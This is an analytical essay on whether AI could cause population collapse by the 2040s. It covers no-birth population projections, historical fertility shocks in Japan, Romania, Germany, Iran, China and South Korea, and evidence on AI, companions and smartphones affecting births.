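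| Year | Population | Deaths per year since the previous row | Age of the youngest people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 8.06 billion | – | 0 |
| 2029 | 7.73 billion | 66 million | 5 |
| 2034 | 7.37 billion | 72 million | 10 |
| 2039 | 6.97 billion | 79 million | 15 |
| 2044 | 6.54 billion | 86 million | 20 |

After twenty years without births, the population has fallen by 18.8%, or about 1% a year. The decline accelerates because the large cohorts born in the second half of the twentieth century are reaching the ages at which most people die. The population falls to 4.5 billion in 2064, 2.3 billion in 2084 and 480 million in 2104.

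The population reaches zero in 2134. That date depends on an assumption about the oldest people, because the Census Bureau's figures put everyone aged 85 and over in one group. Swanson and Tayman assume that nobody lives past 110, so the last people die 25 years after the youngest survivors turn 85. A few people do live past 110, but the assumption seems reasonable because there would be no younger people to help them.

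Swanson and Tayman repeated the calculation with UN data, which start from 8.23 billion people in 2025, and report a population of about 7.1 billion by 2045. This is over half a billion more than the Census Bureau data give for 2044. The different starting totals explain less than 200 million of the gap. The gap nearly disappears twenty years later, when the two calculations give 4.6 billion and 4.5 billion.

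The 7.1 billion figure is probably a mistake. For the population to fall from 8.23 billion to 7.1 billion, deaths would have to average only 57 million a year, fewer than the 63 million in 2025, even though it would be ageing rapidly. The figure is very close to what the method should give for 2040, so Swanson and Tayman may have read off the wrong five-year step.

As another check, the UN projects about 9.4 billion people in 2045, 1.2 billion more than in 2025. Births should stay near 132 million a year, because the number of women of childbearing age is rising while births per woman slowly fall. That makes 2.64 billion births in twenty years, which implies about 1.44 billion deaths, or 72 million a year. Without those births, the population in 2045 would be about 6.8 billion, or slightly more, because some of the projected deaths are of children born during those twenty years.

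The UN's figures imply a population loss of about 17%, compared with Swanson and Tayman's 18.8%. Swanson and Tayman's constant death rates are probably slightly too high, because they include pandemic deaths and the UN expects life expectancy to rise from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054. Better medicine could reduce the loss further, but without births a population cannot grow even if nobody dies.

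The starting population for 2026 to 2046 is higher. Statistics Times' *Demographics of World* (2026), which uses UN data, puts it at 8.30 billion. A loss of 17% to 19% would leave 6.7 to 6.9 billion people. If conceptions stopped now but existing pregnancies continued, about 100 million babies would still be born over the next nine months. The population in 2046 would then be roughly 6.8 to 7.0 billion, about the same as in the early 2010s.

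### Who would do the work

The calculation assumes that people keep dying at ordinary rates, which might not hold in a world without children. In *Humans could all be gone in 100 years*, the anthropologist Michael Little (2025) expects the decline to begin slowly. He argues that eventually too few young people would be coming of age to do essential work, and societies would quickly collapse as they lost the ability to produce food and provide healthcare. For the same reason, Swanson and Tayman think that humanity would be "effectively gone" by 2089, when everyone would be at least 65. That is 45 years before the last person would otherwise die.

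However, a shortage of workers can't cause such a collapse in the first twenty years. Everyone who will turn 20 before 2044 was already alive in 2024, so the missing births don't reduce the workforce until then. The number of people aged 20 to 64 would grow from 4.6 billion to 5.3 billion by 2044. Their share of the population would rise from 57.3% to 80.6%, because there would be no children. People aged 65 and over would nearly double their share, to 19.4%, but working-age people would still outnumber them by four to one.

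After 2044 the workforce would have no 20-year-olds, then no 25-year-olds, and so on, so the crisis Little describes would build up between the 2050s and the 2080s. AI might make it less severe. Qi notes that automation, robotics and AI may reduce the labour needed to maintain a society. If machines could farm, nurse and run power stations, the lack of young adults need not be fatal. Swanson and Tayman's date of 2089 depends on the assumption that only humans can provide care.

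Demographic projections can't rule out societies breaking down earlier for other reasons. Schools and maternity wards would close within a few years, and people might stop investing, or obeying governments, if they believed humanity had no future. Swanson and Tayman mention the film *Children of Men* (2006), in which England has kept some civil order about twenty years after births ended, while most other complex societies have collapsed or are collapsing.

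### Half as many births, or one child per woman

Less extreme cases are more relevant to forecasts about AI, since hardly anyone expects births to stop completely. The same Census Bureau data and constant death rates give these results:

| Births after 2024 | Population in 2044 | Population in 2064 |
|---|---|---|
| Same number as now | 9.10 billion | 9.59 billion |
| Half as many | 7.82 billion | 7.05 billion |
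| One child per woman | 7.68 billion | 6.45 billion |
| None | 6.54 billion | 4.52 billion |

If the number of births halved overnight and stayed at that level, the world would have about 1.3 billion fewer people after twenty years than if births had not changed. But the population would be only 3% smaller than in 2024, because births would roughly match deaths at first and fall behind them only slowly.

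A fall to one child per woman would be a slightly larger change. World fertility is about 2.3 children per woman, so births would fall by more than half, to around 58 million a year, and the population would be 7.7 billion in 2044. If women had no children at all, the population in 2044 would be lower by another 1.1 billion.

The one-child world shrinks much faster after 2044, because the small cohorts born since 2024 begin to replace their parents' generation in having children. The number of people aged 15 to 44 falls from about 3.7 billion in 2039 to 2.0 billion in 2064. By 2084 the total population is 4.6 billion, roughly what it would have been in 2064 in the world without births.

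All of these cases assume the change happens at once. If births instead fell evenly to half their present number over the twenty years, the population would grow to roughly 8.5 billion in 2044, about 650 million fewer people than if births had stayed the same.

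## The fastest recorded changes in birth rates

In several countries births have halved in much less than twenty years, and in Romania they nearly doubled in a single year. The causes of such changes include a superstition, an abortion ban and the collapse of a state. The changes look larger when measured by annual fertility rates than by the number of children women end up having, and smaller still when measured by total population.

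### Japan's Fire Horse years

About a quarter fewer babies were born in Japan in 1966, a Fire Horse year, than in 1965. Fire Horse years occur every sixty years, and girls born in them are said to bring bad luck in marriage. *Increased induced abortion rate in 1966* (1975) puts the shortfall at about 463,000 births. The World Bank gives a total fertility rate of 1.6 for that year, compared with 2.0 to 2.1 in the rest of the 1960s.

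Abortion explains little of this. The 1975 study counted 65,000 induced abortions, compared with the 46,200 expected from the trend, and the difference is only 4% of the missing births. *The Year of the Fire Horse*, an article on the Japanese website Nippon.com, concludes by elimination that many young married couples deliberately avoided pregnancy. They had plenty of warning, because newspapers, magazines and television had been discussing the coming year since 1964, sometimes telling people to ignore the superstition.

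So a belief cut a large country's births by a quarter without any law, epidemic or new technology. But births did not fall in the first half of 2026, the next Fire Horse year. Xinhua's *Births to Japanese nationals rise for 1st time in 11 years* (2026) reports 320,458 births in those six months, up 0.4%, probably helped by a rise in marriages in 2024 and 2025. Figures for the second half could still be worse, but so far there has been no drop like the one in 1966.

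### Romania's abortion ban

In October 1966 Romania's dictator, Nicolae Ceaușescu, unexpectedly banned abortion for most women and cut off the supply of modern contraceptives. Abortion had been the main method of birth control, with four abortions for every live birth in 1965. *The Supply of Birth Control Methods, Education and Fertility* (Pop-Eleches, 2009) reports that the birth rate rose from 14.3 per thousand people in 1966 to 27.4 in 1967, and the total fertility rate from 1.9 to 3.7 children per woman.

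The TFR soon began to fall again as people found illegal ways to limit births, reaching 2.9 by 1970. Many women died, and by the late 1980s Romania's maternal mortality rate was ten times that of any other European country. When a new government lifted the ban in December 1989, fertility dropped by 30% almost immediately.

How many extra children Romanian women had over their lifetimes is less clear. Geruso and Spears compare Romania with Bulgaria, which was also communist but had no such decree. In an extract printed in Marginal Revolution's *Can government coerce women into having more babies?* (2026), they find no large, lasting rise in Romanian cohort fertility relative to Bulgaria's. Their explanation is that a woman who had an unplanned baby in 1968 could avoid pregnancy later and still have the number of children she wanted.

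Pop-Eleches compared Romanian women with Hungarian women and got a different result. Romanian women who spent most of their childbearing years under the ban had about half a child more, an increase of 25%. Stone (2026), in *Coercive Pronatalism Worked And Was Evil*, also disputes the comparison with Bulgaria, because it uses only one country and doesn't account for how long each cohort lived under the decree. He used an average of several neighbouring countries instead and found that the cohorts most exposed to the decree had the largest families. He attributes some of this to the cash benefits that came with the decree.

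Stone campaigns for higher birth rates and published this in a blog post, so some caution is reasonable. But Pop-Eleches reached a similar conclusion years earlier from census data, and the ban probably raised lifetime fertility. An increase of a quarter is still far less than the near doubling of the TFR in 1967.

### Eastern Germany and the effect of delay

Monthly fertility rates in East Germany dropped almost exactly nine months after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, according to *East Germany Overtakes West Germany* (Goldstein and Kreyenfeld, 2010). *Employment Careers and the Timing of First Births in East Germany* (Kreyenfeld, 2000) gives 180,000 births for 1990 and 110,000 for 1991, a fall of 39%. Annual births eventually fell by 60%.

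Births in East Germany fell partly because large numbers of people moved west and had children there. *A Comparison of East and West German Fertility Patterns* therefore treats the total fertility rate (TFR) as the better measure, since it allows for the number and ages of the women who stayed. The TFR also fell sharply, from 1.5 in 1990 to 1.0 in 1991 and 0.8 in 1992.

Much of this was delay. East German women had typically become mothers at about 22, five years earlier than women in the west, so those who were still childless could wait several years without approaching the biological limit. The Washington Examiner's *The true shape of the baby bust* gives an extreme example of delay. In an invented country, every woman has two babies in her mid-20s, until the culture changes and women have them in their mid-30s. Births collapse for ten years, although every woman still has two children.

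Now suppose the change is gradual, and the age at which women have children rises by half a year every year. If it is 25 this year, it will be 25½ next year and 26 the year after, so a woman who is 24 now reaches it in two years instead of one. Only half as many women reach the age of childbearing in each calendar year, so births and the TFR are half what they would otherwise be. In general:

observed TFR = TFR without the delay × (1 − r)

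Here r is the number of years by which the average age at childbearing rises in one year. Dividing the observed TFR by (1 − r) therefore removes the effect of delay. The demographers John Bongaarts and Griffith Feeney proposed this correction in 1998. In eastern Germany the average age at first birth rose by about one year between 2001 and 2008, so r was about 0.14. The TFR in 2008 was 1.4, so the corrected TFR is 1.4 ÷ 0.86, or about 1.6. Goldstein and Kreyenfeld also get about 1.6 from a more careful calculation that treats first, second and later children separately.

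The correction assumes that women of all ages delay births by the same amount, which was not quite true in eastern Germany. But its result agrees with the lifetime fertility of eastern German women born in 1963, who had an average of 1.7 children.

Delay explains only part of the collapse. Women born between 1965 and 1970 had often had one child just before unification, and many of them never had a second. Goldstein and Kreyenfeld conclude that lifetime childbearing fell, though by much less than the TFR. Women born later postponed their first child until the economy was more settled, and they were more likely to have a second.

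However, a birth delayed past 2046 reduces that year's population as much as one that never happens. If parents put off having a baby from 2044 to 2049, the 2046 total is one person smaller. The women in the Washington Examiner's example have as many children as before, but their country's population is missing ten years of births for as long as the people born in those years would have lived.

### Halving in a decade in Iran and China

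The biggest sustained falls began at high fertility. Abbasi-Shavazi, Lutz and colleagues (2008), in *Education and the World's Most Rapid Fertility Decline in Iran*, give these figures for Iran:

| Year | TFR |
|---|---|
| 1980 | 7.0 |
| 1988 | 5.6 |
| 1996 | 2.8 |
| 2000 | 2.2 |
| 2006 | 1.9 |

Iran's fertility rate halved between 1988 and 1996, falling by about 8% a year. Population Reference Bureau's *Iran Achieves Replacement-Level Fertility* gives a rate of 2.0 births per woman for 2000. Abbasi Shavazi and McDonald's *Fertility Decline in the Islamic Republic of Iran* gives 2.1 and calls the fall the largest and fastest ever recorded.

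The Iranian government revived its family planning programme in 1989, and most of the decline came after that, but fertility had started to fall in the mid-1980s, when Iran had no such policy. Schooling was expanding quickly at the same time, and the share of rural women aged 20 to 24 who could read rose from 36.5% in 1986 to 77.9% in 1996. Rural health workers also visited women regularly with advice and contraceptives. Fertility fell in the countryside as well as the cities, with the rural rate dropping from 8.4 births per woman in 1980 to 2.1 in 2006.

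China's TFR fell about as fast in the 1970s, from nearly 6 to about 2.75, before the one-child policy began. *The Limits and Consequences of Population Policy* (Babiarz, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studied an earlier government campaign, "Later, Longer, Fewer", which pressed couples to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children. Provinces introduced the campaign at different times, so the researchers could compare them.

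*Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026), a post on the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics, cites an estimate that the campaign caused 30.6% of the decline, or almost one birth per woman. The campaign raised the median age at first birth by only five months, so most of its effect came from women having fewer children rather than having them later. It also led to about 180,000 additional "missing girls", as some parents who wanted sons neglected or killed their daughters.

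*Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China* (Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng, 2019) gives the same campaign a larger role. It estimates the fertility of a "synthetic China" without the policies and finds that the campaign was critical, while the one-child policy mattered much less. By either estimate, a harsh national campaign did not produce China's decline by itself, because families were already having fewer children, as they were in Iran before 1989.

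### China and South Korea today

China's births are falling faster now than its fertility did in the 1970s. Births fell from 14.7 million in 2019 to 7.9 million in 2025, according to *China's birth rate fell to a record low last year* (2026) by BOFIT, the Bank of Finland's research institute for emerging economies. That is a 46% fall in six years, or nearly 10% a year. In 2025 alone, births fell by 1.62 million, or 17%, according to RTÉ's *China's birth rate falls to lowest on record* (2026).

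The last figure probably exaggerates the trend, because 2024 was a Dragon year, which many Chinese parents consider lucky. Births also depend on the number of young women, so they can fall faster than fertility does. But BOFIT puts China's TFR below 1.0. Births in China tend to follow marriages, which have fallen from more than 10 million in 2018 to about 6 million, despite child benefits, cheaper preschools and cash for newlyweds.

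South Korea is the main example of a rise in birth rates. Its TFR rose from 0.72 in 2023 to 0.80 in 2025, and The Korea Times' *Births in Korea jump 12.2% in September, fastest nine-month growth on record* (2026) puts it at 0.90 in the third quarter of 2026. There were 218,896 births in the first nine months of 2026, up 14.3% on the same period of 2025, which is the fastest January-to-September increase since records began in 1981.

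Officials credit more marriages, a larger number of people in their 30s and more positive attitudes towards having children. Birth rates by age suggest that many of these babies were postponed. The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026) gives the yearly births per thousand women:

| Age of women | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 29 | 30.6 | 21.2 |
| 30 to 34 | 78.9 | 73.1 |
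| 35 to 39 | 42.3 | 52.1 |

The gain among women in their late 30s was about as large as the loss among those in their late 20s. The average age of mothers was still rising by 0.2 years a year in 2025, so the delay correction would put that year's TFR at roughly 0.80 ÷ 0.8 = 1.0. This estimate is crude because it mixes first and later children, but it suggests that South Korean fertility could rise somewhat further just because postponement slows, though it would still be less than half of replacement.

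There were 11.7% fewer marriages in September than a year earlier. Officials say couples were waiting for a holiday to pass and for a subsidy that starts in 2027. If the officials are wrong, the rise in births may not last long.

### Whether low fertility lasts

Cohort fertility is a better guide to whether such a recovery can reach replacement level. In *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, Geruso and Spears use the Human Fertility Database, a collection of official birth statistics mostly from rich countries. As quoted in Sex, Drugs and Economics, they found that cohort fertility has at some point fallen below 1.9 in 24 of these countries, and that no later cohort in any of them has returned to 2.1. They also conclude that no policy to raise births has permanently restored replacement fertility.

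Cohort fertility has changed slowly as well as persistently. Geruso and Spears (2025), in *Childless or Child-fewer?*, compare the latest cohorts with those born twenty years earlier. On average, lifetime fertility fell by 0.25 children, which is less than eastern Germany's TFR lost in one year. They split this into two parts, using the fact that:

cohort fertility = share of women who have children × average number of children among those women

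Rising childlessness accounts for 0.09 of the 0.25, or 38%, and smaller families among mothers account for the other 0.16. In many of the cohorts in the data, even mothers averaged fewer than 2.1 children each, so persuading childless people to become parents would not be enough to return those populations to replacement.

This pattern may not always hold. The 24 countries are similar in many ways and reached low fertility within a few decades of each other, so they provide less evidence than 24 independent cases would. Fertility did rise in many countries during the baby boom after the Second World War. The newest cohorts in the *Childless or Child-fewer?* data were born in the late 1970s, and nobody will know for another decade or more how many children South Korean women now in their early 30s will have. Geruso and Spears themselves call persistent low fertility "a likely future", which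 seems about right. A return to replacement by 2046 would be unprecedented, but it is arithmetically and biologically possible.

### How little the totals moved

A change in births alters the population by the percentage change multiplied by the birth rate. Romania had 14.3 births per thousand people in 1966, or 1.43% of its population, and the birth rate rose by 92%. The extra babies therefore added 0.92 × 1.43% = 1.3% to the population. The same calculation for the other shocks gives:

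| Shock | Change in births | Babies gained or lost that year, as a share of the population |
|---|---|---|
| Japan, 1966 | −25% | −0.5% |
| Romania, 1967 | +92% | +1.3% |
| Eastern Germany, 1991 | −39% | −0.4% |
| China, 2025 | −17% | −0.1% |
| South Korea, first nine months of 2026 | +14% | +0.05% |

Eastern Germany's population fell quickly, from 16 million in 1990 to about 15 million by the mid-1990s, according to The Independent. The fall in births explains perhaps half of that loss, and migration to the west explains much of the rest.

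According to a reconstruction by Abbasi-Shavazi and colleagues, the number of people aged 15 and over in Iran grew from 31 million in 1990 to 43 million in 2000. Fertility was collapsing, but the people who turned 15 in that decade came from the large cohorts born before the collapse.

Births in China fell by nearly half between 2019 and 2025. The country had 7.92 million births and 11.31 million deaths in 2025, according to the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026), so its population fell by 3.39 million, or 0.24%, to 1,404.89 million. With as many births as in 2019, it would have grown by 3.39 million, or 0.24%, instead.

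Caixin Global's *China's population decline accelerates as births hit modern era low in 2025* (2026) lists population losses of 850,000 in 2022, 2.08 million in 2023 and 1.39 million in 2024. From 2022 to 2025, China's population fell by 7.7 million, or 0.55%.

Further falls in births can speed up population decline only to a limited extent, because births are already low. China's annual births now equal 0.56% of its population. If births stopped completely, the population would shrink by 0.80% a year instead of 0.24%. After that, the rate of decline would depend on how fast deaths increased.

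Japan is further along, with 918,253 more deaths than births in 2025, according to Japan Herald's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*. That is about 0.75% of its population, nearly the rate at which the world would shrink in its first year without births. Japan's rate is this high despite hundreds of thousands of births a year because its people are much older than the world average.

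### Forecasts that missed

In 2023 Japan's National Institute of Population and Social Security Research projected that annual births would fall below 680,000 by 2040. They fell to 671,236 in 2025, about fifteen years early.

The UN's projection for China proved wrong over a much shorter period. According to BOFIT, the UN's 2024 projections put births at 8.7 million in 2025 and above 8 million a year until the late 2040s. Actual births in 2025 were 9% lower than projected, already under 8 million.

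Forecasters have also been too pessimistic. In the 1990s some researchers saw no reason to expect eastern German fertility to return to the western level, since unemployment was so high. Fertility reached that level by 2008, although the eastern economy was still much weaker. The researchers had mistaken a delay in births for a permanent loss. The US Social Security Administration may be making the opposite mistake. According to the Washington Examiner, it assumes that the American birth rate will rise by 20% in the coming decades, partly because it interprets today's low rates as delay. If Geruso and Spears are right about cohort fertility, that rise may not happen.

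These errors are large relative to births but small relative to the total population. If births in China fell 0.8 million short of projections every year for twenty years, the country would have 16 million fewer people than projected, or 1.1% of its population. The gap would be wider if births kept falling.

### What the records imply for a future with AI

The records show that birth rates can change within about nine months of an event. In Japan, a widely shared belief was enough to change them. If AI changed how many people want children, for whatever reason, births could change substantially within a year or two.

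There are some reasons to think AI could break these records. They all come from single countries or parts of countries, and world births have never fallen nearly as fast. AI could affect most countries at once, unlike a revolution in Germany or a health programme in Iran. The sharpest shocks also faded, because the unlucky year ended or people adapted to the new law. A cause that persisted or grew stronger might have a more lasting effect. Nobody knows how low fertility can go, either. Seoul's TFR was only 0.63 in 2025, even though South Korea's national rate was rising.

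Other features of these cases suggest that future declines could be slower or smaller. Iran and China halved their fertility from a level at which many couples had more children than they wanted, and most of the world no longer has fertility that high. South Korea's fertility has risen since 2023, which shows that very low fertility does not always keep falling.

Suppose births worldwide fell as fast as China's did between 2019 and 2025, the fastest of these declines. They would drop from 132 million a year to 71 million by 2032. If they then stayed level, and death rates were ordinary, the world would have roughly 8.2 to 8.4 billion people in 2046, about as many as today. If births instead kept falling at that pace until 2046, only 17 million babies would be born that year, and the population would be about 7.8 billion, 6% smaller than now.

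## Whether AI could lower birth rates enough to matter by the 2040s

The idea that AI will empty the world by putting people off parenthood depends on four claims:

1. AI changes how people work, find partners or spend their free time.
2. These changes lower fertility.
3. The fall is large and happens in most of the world.
4. The population therefore collapses within a couple of decades.

The first claim is already partly true. The second is plausible, although AI could also raise fertility. No study appears to have measured AI's effect on births, so the third is a guess. The fourth does not follow from the others, because even if conceptions stopped today, the world would still have roughly 6.8 to 7.0 billion people in 2046.

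### Jobs, dating and ideals of parenthood

Caixin's commentary *The AI Economy Is Accelerating the Global Baby Bust* (2026) warns that AI could speed up the decline in world fertility, which fell from 2.7 children per woman in 2000 to 2.2 in 2023. But ChatGPT came out only in November 2022, so nearly all of that decline had other causes.

Adserà's *Artificial intelligence and fertility* (2025) is a more careful review of how AI might affect family life over the next twenty years. People who are unemployed or on unstable contracts tend to have fewer children, so AI could lower fertility by making work less secure. Economists disagree about how much less secure it has made work so far. Employers could also use AI to monitor staff more closely and get longer hours out of them, leaving them less time for family.

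AI's effect on birth rates depends largely on whose pay changes. According to an International Monetary Fund report that Adserà cites, women and educated workers are more likely to have jobs exposed to AI, but many of them have skills that AI would make more valuable. In the Institute for Family Studies' *What Will Artificial Intelligence Do to Birthrates?*, Daniel Hess, who campaigns for higher birth rates, worries more about men. Men with higher incomes tend to have more children, while women with higher incomes tend to have fewer. Hess therefore expects births to fall if AI mainly takes men's jobs.

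AI also affects who meets whom. Since 2013 more American couples have met online than in any other way, and dating apps tend to pair people with similar education. Adserà worries that two graduates may have children late but can afford them, while people with less education and unstable work may struggle to find a partner at all. But highly educated women in Germany were more likely to marry men they met online than those they met elsewhere. Couples who met online also share routine housework more equally, which may make women more willing to have children.

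Algorithms choose much of what people read about what parenthood costs and the right age for it. Adserà calls for more research on whether this changes how many children people want or have.

### AI companions

Some people might prefer a chatbot to a human partner. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of American adults who use the internet have social interactions with AI chatbots, but most of these are presumably not romantic. In the Institute for Family Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships*, a 2024 survey, 7% of single young adults were open to an AI romantic partner, including fewer than 1% who already had one. Another 71% were uncomfortable with the idea or opposed to it.

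*Simulated Soulmates*, a later survey by the Institute for Family Studies, found more use among people who had a human partner. Of young adults who were dating, engaged or married, 15% regularly used chatbots that simulate a committed romantic partner. The chatbots had evidently not replaced their human partners, but could still lead couples to have less sex or fewer children.

Grace, Li and Ajao-Rotimi's *Digital Desire* reviews 32 studies of relationships with AI. Some users became less interested in human romance, which the review concludes could plausibly delay or prevent births. But the surveys and interviews covered between 8 and 1,131 users each, and the reviewers say longer studies are needed to confirm any effect on whole populations.

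In July 2026 China banned companion chatbots from encouraging deep emotional dependence and from forming virtual relationships with minors, according to The News International's *China targets AI companion chatbots as birth rates crisis deepens* (2026). *China cracks down on chatbot romances as birthrate crisis worsens* (Compton, 2026) also connects the rules with China's record-low birth rate. The rules are not evidence that chatbots have lowered the birth rate, since Chinese births were falling steeply before AI companions became common.

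Suppose AI companions led a tenth of all women to have no children, and that these women would otherwise have had average-sized families. Births would fall by a tenth, or 13 million a year. After twenty years the world would have about 250 million fewer people than otherwise, less than 3% of its population.

### How AI could raise fertility

Robots could make parenthood less work. Adserà cites a survey of 65 AI researchers in Japan and Britain, who estimated that within a decade machines could free up 39% of the time people spend on domestic tasks, with 44% for housework but only 28% for care. Hess objects that no robot can yet replace a babysitter. People might also use the time saved on housework for something other than raising children. The spread of household appliances in the twentieth century helped more women take paid jobs.

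More flexible work might raise birth rates. *Work from Home and Fertility* (Davis, Aksoy and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that asked American women aged 20 to 39 how permanently gaining or losing the option to work from home would affect the number of children they planned. Gaining it raised the number by 0.15, and losing it lowered the number by 0.10. The paper also estimates from census survey data that the spread of home working since the pandemic led to 68,000 extra American births in 2024, or about 2% of the total. That estimate assumes the link between home working and births is causal. AI might extend home working, but it could also destroy the office jobs that people do from home.

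AI may also help people who want children but cannot conceive. Fertility clinics use it to choose embryos and adjust drug doses. The Washington Examiner's *Why innovations in fertility care could further delay childbearing* describes a system that has led to a pregnancy by finding sperm too scarce for technicians to see. As the title suggests, better treatment could encourage people to wait longer to have children, and according to the article, it is unlikely to reverse population decline. Treatment is also expensive, so the benefits may go mostly to wealthier couples.

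AI could also raise birth rates by making people richer, if they spend some of the money on having children. In the economic model in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI raises fertility slightly for this reason, while longer lives lower it. This is only a model, and people in rich countries have fewer children than people in poor ones, so higher incomes alone may not raise birth rates much.

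### Studies of automation

*Artificial intelligence and population growth*, a study of Chinese cities from 2008 to 2020, comes closest to measuring the effect of AI itself. Populations grew faster in cities where AI developed faster, and a "one-fold increase" in AI development was associated with 0.24 percentage points more growth. But a city's population also grows when people move there for work, so this is weak evidence about births. The data also end before chatbots became widespread.

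Research on industrial robots provides better evidence about jobs. Matysiak, Andersson and Hardy (2026), in *Technological Change, Labour Markets and Family Behaviours in Sweden*, linked population registers from 1994 to 2017 with the number of robots in each industry. Workers with low or medium education were less likely to have children if robots were spreading in their industry. The effect on highly educated workers was neutral or positive, so the two effects partly cancelled out. Sweden's TFR fell from 1.98 in 2010 to 1.43 in 2024, and the paper concludes that robots are unlikely to explain much of that fall.

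AI could have a different effect because it can do the work of graduates. The people who gained from robots may lose from AI, and their gains would then no longer offset the losses of less educated workers. The Swedish result shows that a technology can change many jobs without causing a collapse in births, but it doesn't show that AI's effect will be small.

### The iPhone and American births

The smartphone is the closest precedent for a digital technology changing birth rates. American births per 1,000 women aged 15 to 44 fell by 22% between 2007 and 2024. In *Is the iPhone Birth Control?*, Myers and Hooper (2026) tried to measure how much of the early part of this fall the iPhone caused.

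Myers and Hooper's method depends on a business deal that restricted iPhones in the US to AT&T's mobile network from June 2007 to February 2011. The network did not cover the whole country, so they compared 914 counties where it reached more than 90% of people with 1,399 counties where it reached fewer than 10%. Because of the length of pregnancy, 2008 was the first year the iPhone could have affected births.

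Between 2007 and 2011, births per teenager fell by 26.0% in the counties with AT&T coverage and by 13.8% in those without it. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because 66% of people in the average covered county lived in urban areas, compared with 28% in the average uncovered county. Myers and Hooper corrected for this in two ways. One method gives more weight to uncovered counties that resembled the covered ones in racial makeup, politics and how urban they were. The other gives more weight to counties where births had followed a similar trend before the iPhone.

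| Age of women | Fall in births, matching similar counties | Fall in births, matching earlier trends |
|---|---|---|
| 15 to 19 | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| 20 to 24 | 3.2% | 6.6% |
| 25 to 29 | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| 30 to 34 | 2.7% | 3.6% |

These are averages for 2008 to 2011. For all women aged 15 to 44, the second method gives a fall of 4.8%. Scaled up to the whole country, the estimates imply that the iPhone accounted for between 33% and 52% of the fall in the national birth rate from 2007 to 2011. They do not cover the larger fall since then.

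Myers and Hooper suggest that people with iPhones spent less time with friends, watched more pornography and found information about contraception more easily. National survey data are consistent with this explanation but can't test it. Between 2003 and 2024, the time Americans aged 15 to 19 spent with friends outside work and class fell from 141 minutes a day to 43.

Dowd (2026), in *Did the iPhone Cause the Baby Bust?*, doubts that the study isolated the iPhone's effect. AT&T chose to build its network in richer, more urban places, where median household income was $74,000, compared with $56,300 elsewhere. The Great Recession began in December 2007, and the housing crash hit cities particularly hard. If births would have fallen faster in those places without the iPhone, the study would wrongly attribute the difference to it. Dowd suggests checking whether AT&T coverage also predicts housing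 foreclosures, since a link would point to the recession as an explanation.

Early iPhones also seem too limited and too rare to have had such a large effect. There was no App Store until July 2008, and Instagram launched only in October 2010. In 2011 about 12% of women and 13% of men aged 20 to 24 owned an iPhone, or 14% and 15% in areas with AT&T coverage. Myers and Hooper work out what this implies. If people paired up at random, at least one partner in 27% of couples would have had an iPhone:

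1 − (1 − 0.140) × (1 − 0.152) = 0.27

Their second method gives 10.1% fewer births in this age group in 2011. To cause that, the iPhone would have had to reduce births among the affected couples by 0.101 ÷ 0.27, or about 37%, compared with 14% under the first method. They note that a phone can also affect people who don't own one, for instance if their friends go out less, so the true effect on each couple may be smaller.

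Some of the study's own results also raise doubts. It finds no effect among Black women. The first method effectively relies on only 77 of the 1,399 uncovered counties. It also finds a fall in births among women in their early 20s in 2006, two years before the iPhone could have caused one. In the study's favour, coverage by Verizon and Sprint, which did not yet have the iPhone, had no effect on births to women under 25 in 2008 and 2009, even though those networks presumably also covered some kinds of places more than others.

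The iPhone probably had some effect, but 52% of the fall seems too high, and even the lower estimate could include effects of the recession. Some women may also have only delayed having children, since the data stop in 2011 and many of the women were young enough to have them later. The study is still useful for judging how much AI might lower births. Even if its larger estimate is right, one of the most successful consumer products in history reduced births by about 5% in its first few years.

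AI could do more than that, especially if it changed work, dating and leisure together. But to reduce world births, it would have to affect the places where most babies are born. About a third of births are in Africa, so if AI halved births everywhere else but didn't change them there, world births would fall by only a third.

### One hundred million people by 2300

NDTV's *AI May Reduce World Population To 100 Million By 2300, Expert Warns* (2025) reports the best-known forecast of this kind. Subhash Kak, a computer scientist at Oklahoma State University, thinks AI will do most jobs and people will be reluctant to have children who would grow up to be unemployed. Kak attributes the figure of 100 million to unnamed demographers, gives the date as "2300 or 2380", and adds that present trends may not continue.

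The figure is arithmetically possible. To get from 8.2 billion people in 2025 to 100 million in 2300, the population would have to shrink at an average rate of:

ln(8,200 ÷ 100) ÷ 275 = 4.41 ÷ 275 = 1.6% a year

At that rate it halves every 43 years. If fertility stays constant for long enough, the long-run growth rate is roughly the logarithm of the net reproduction rate divided by the average age at childbearing. With a TFR of 1.3, replacement fertility of 2.1 and an average age of 30, this gives:

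ln(1.3 ÷ 2.1) ÷ 30 = −0.48 ÷ 30 = −1.6% a year

Several countries already have a TFR below 1.3, so a world average that low is conceivable. A TFR of about 1.45 would be enough for the later date of 2380.

But the decline could not begin at 1.6% a year. Even with no births, the world would lose only about 1% of its people a year over the first twenty years, because so many of them are young. The decline would then have to be faster later. If there were still 8 billion people in 2060, for example, reaching 100 million by 2300 would take an average decline of 1.8% a year, which corresponds to a TFR of about 1.2.

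The forecast is also far below most long-range projections. *Very long range global population scenarios to 2300*, by Gietel-Basten, Lutz and Scherbov, found that a world TFR that stayed at about 1.5 would leave 2.3 to 2.9 billion people in 2200 and somewhat under a billion in 2300. Population Connection's *Between 2 and 26 billion?* describes a study with a range of 2 to 26 billion for 2300, the low end of which is twenty times Kak's figure. The study assumed that world fertility would never fall below 1.2, or stay that low for long. The reason given was that the population would then shrink by about 40% every generation, but the severity of a decline is not a reason to think it won't happen.

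Kak's forecast doesn't imply a collapse by 2046 or show that AI would be the cause. Kak points to falling populations in Europe, China, Japan and South Korea, where fertility was low long before modern AI. South Korea's births have risen since 2023.

### Whether low fertility corrects itself

No mechanism automatically returns fertility to 2.1 children per woman, because parents rarely consider the size of the world's population when deciding whether to have a child. Fertility might still rise again if a shrinking population made housing cheaper, governments paid parents more, or AI gave people more free time.

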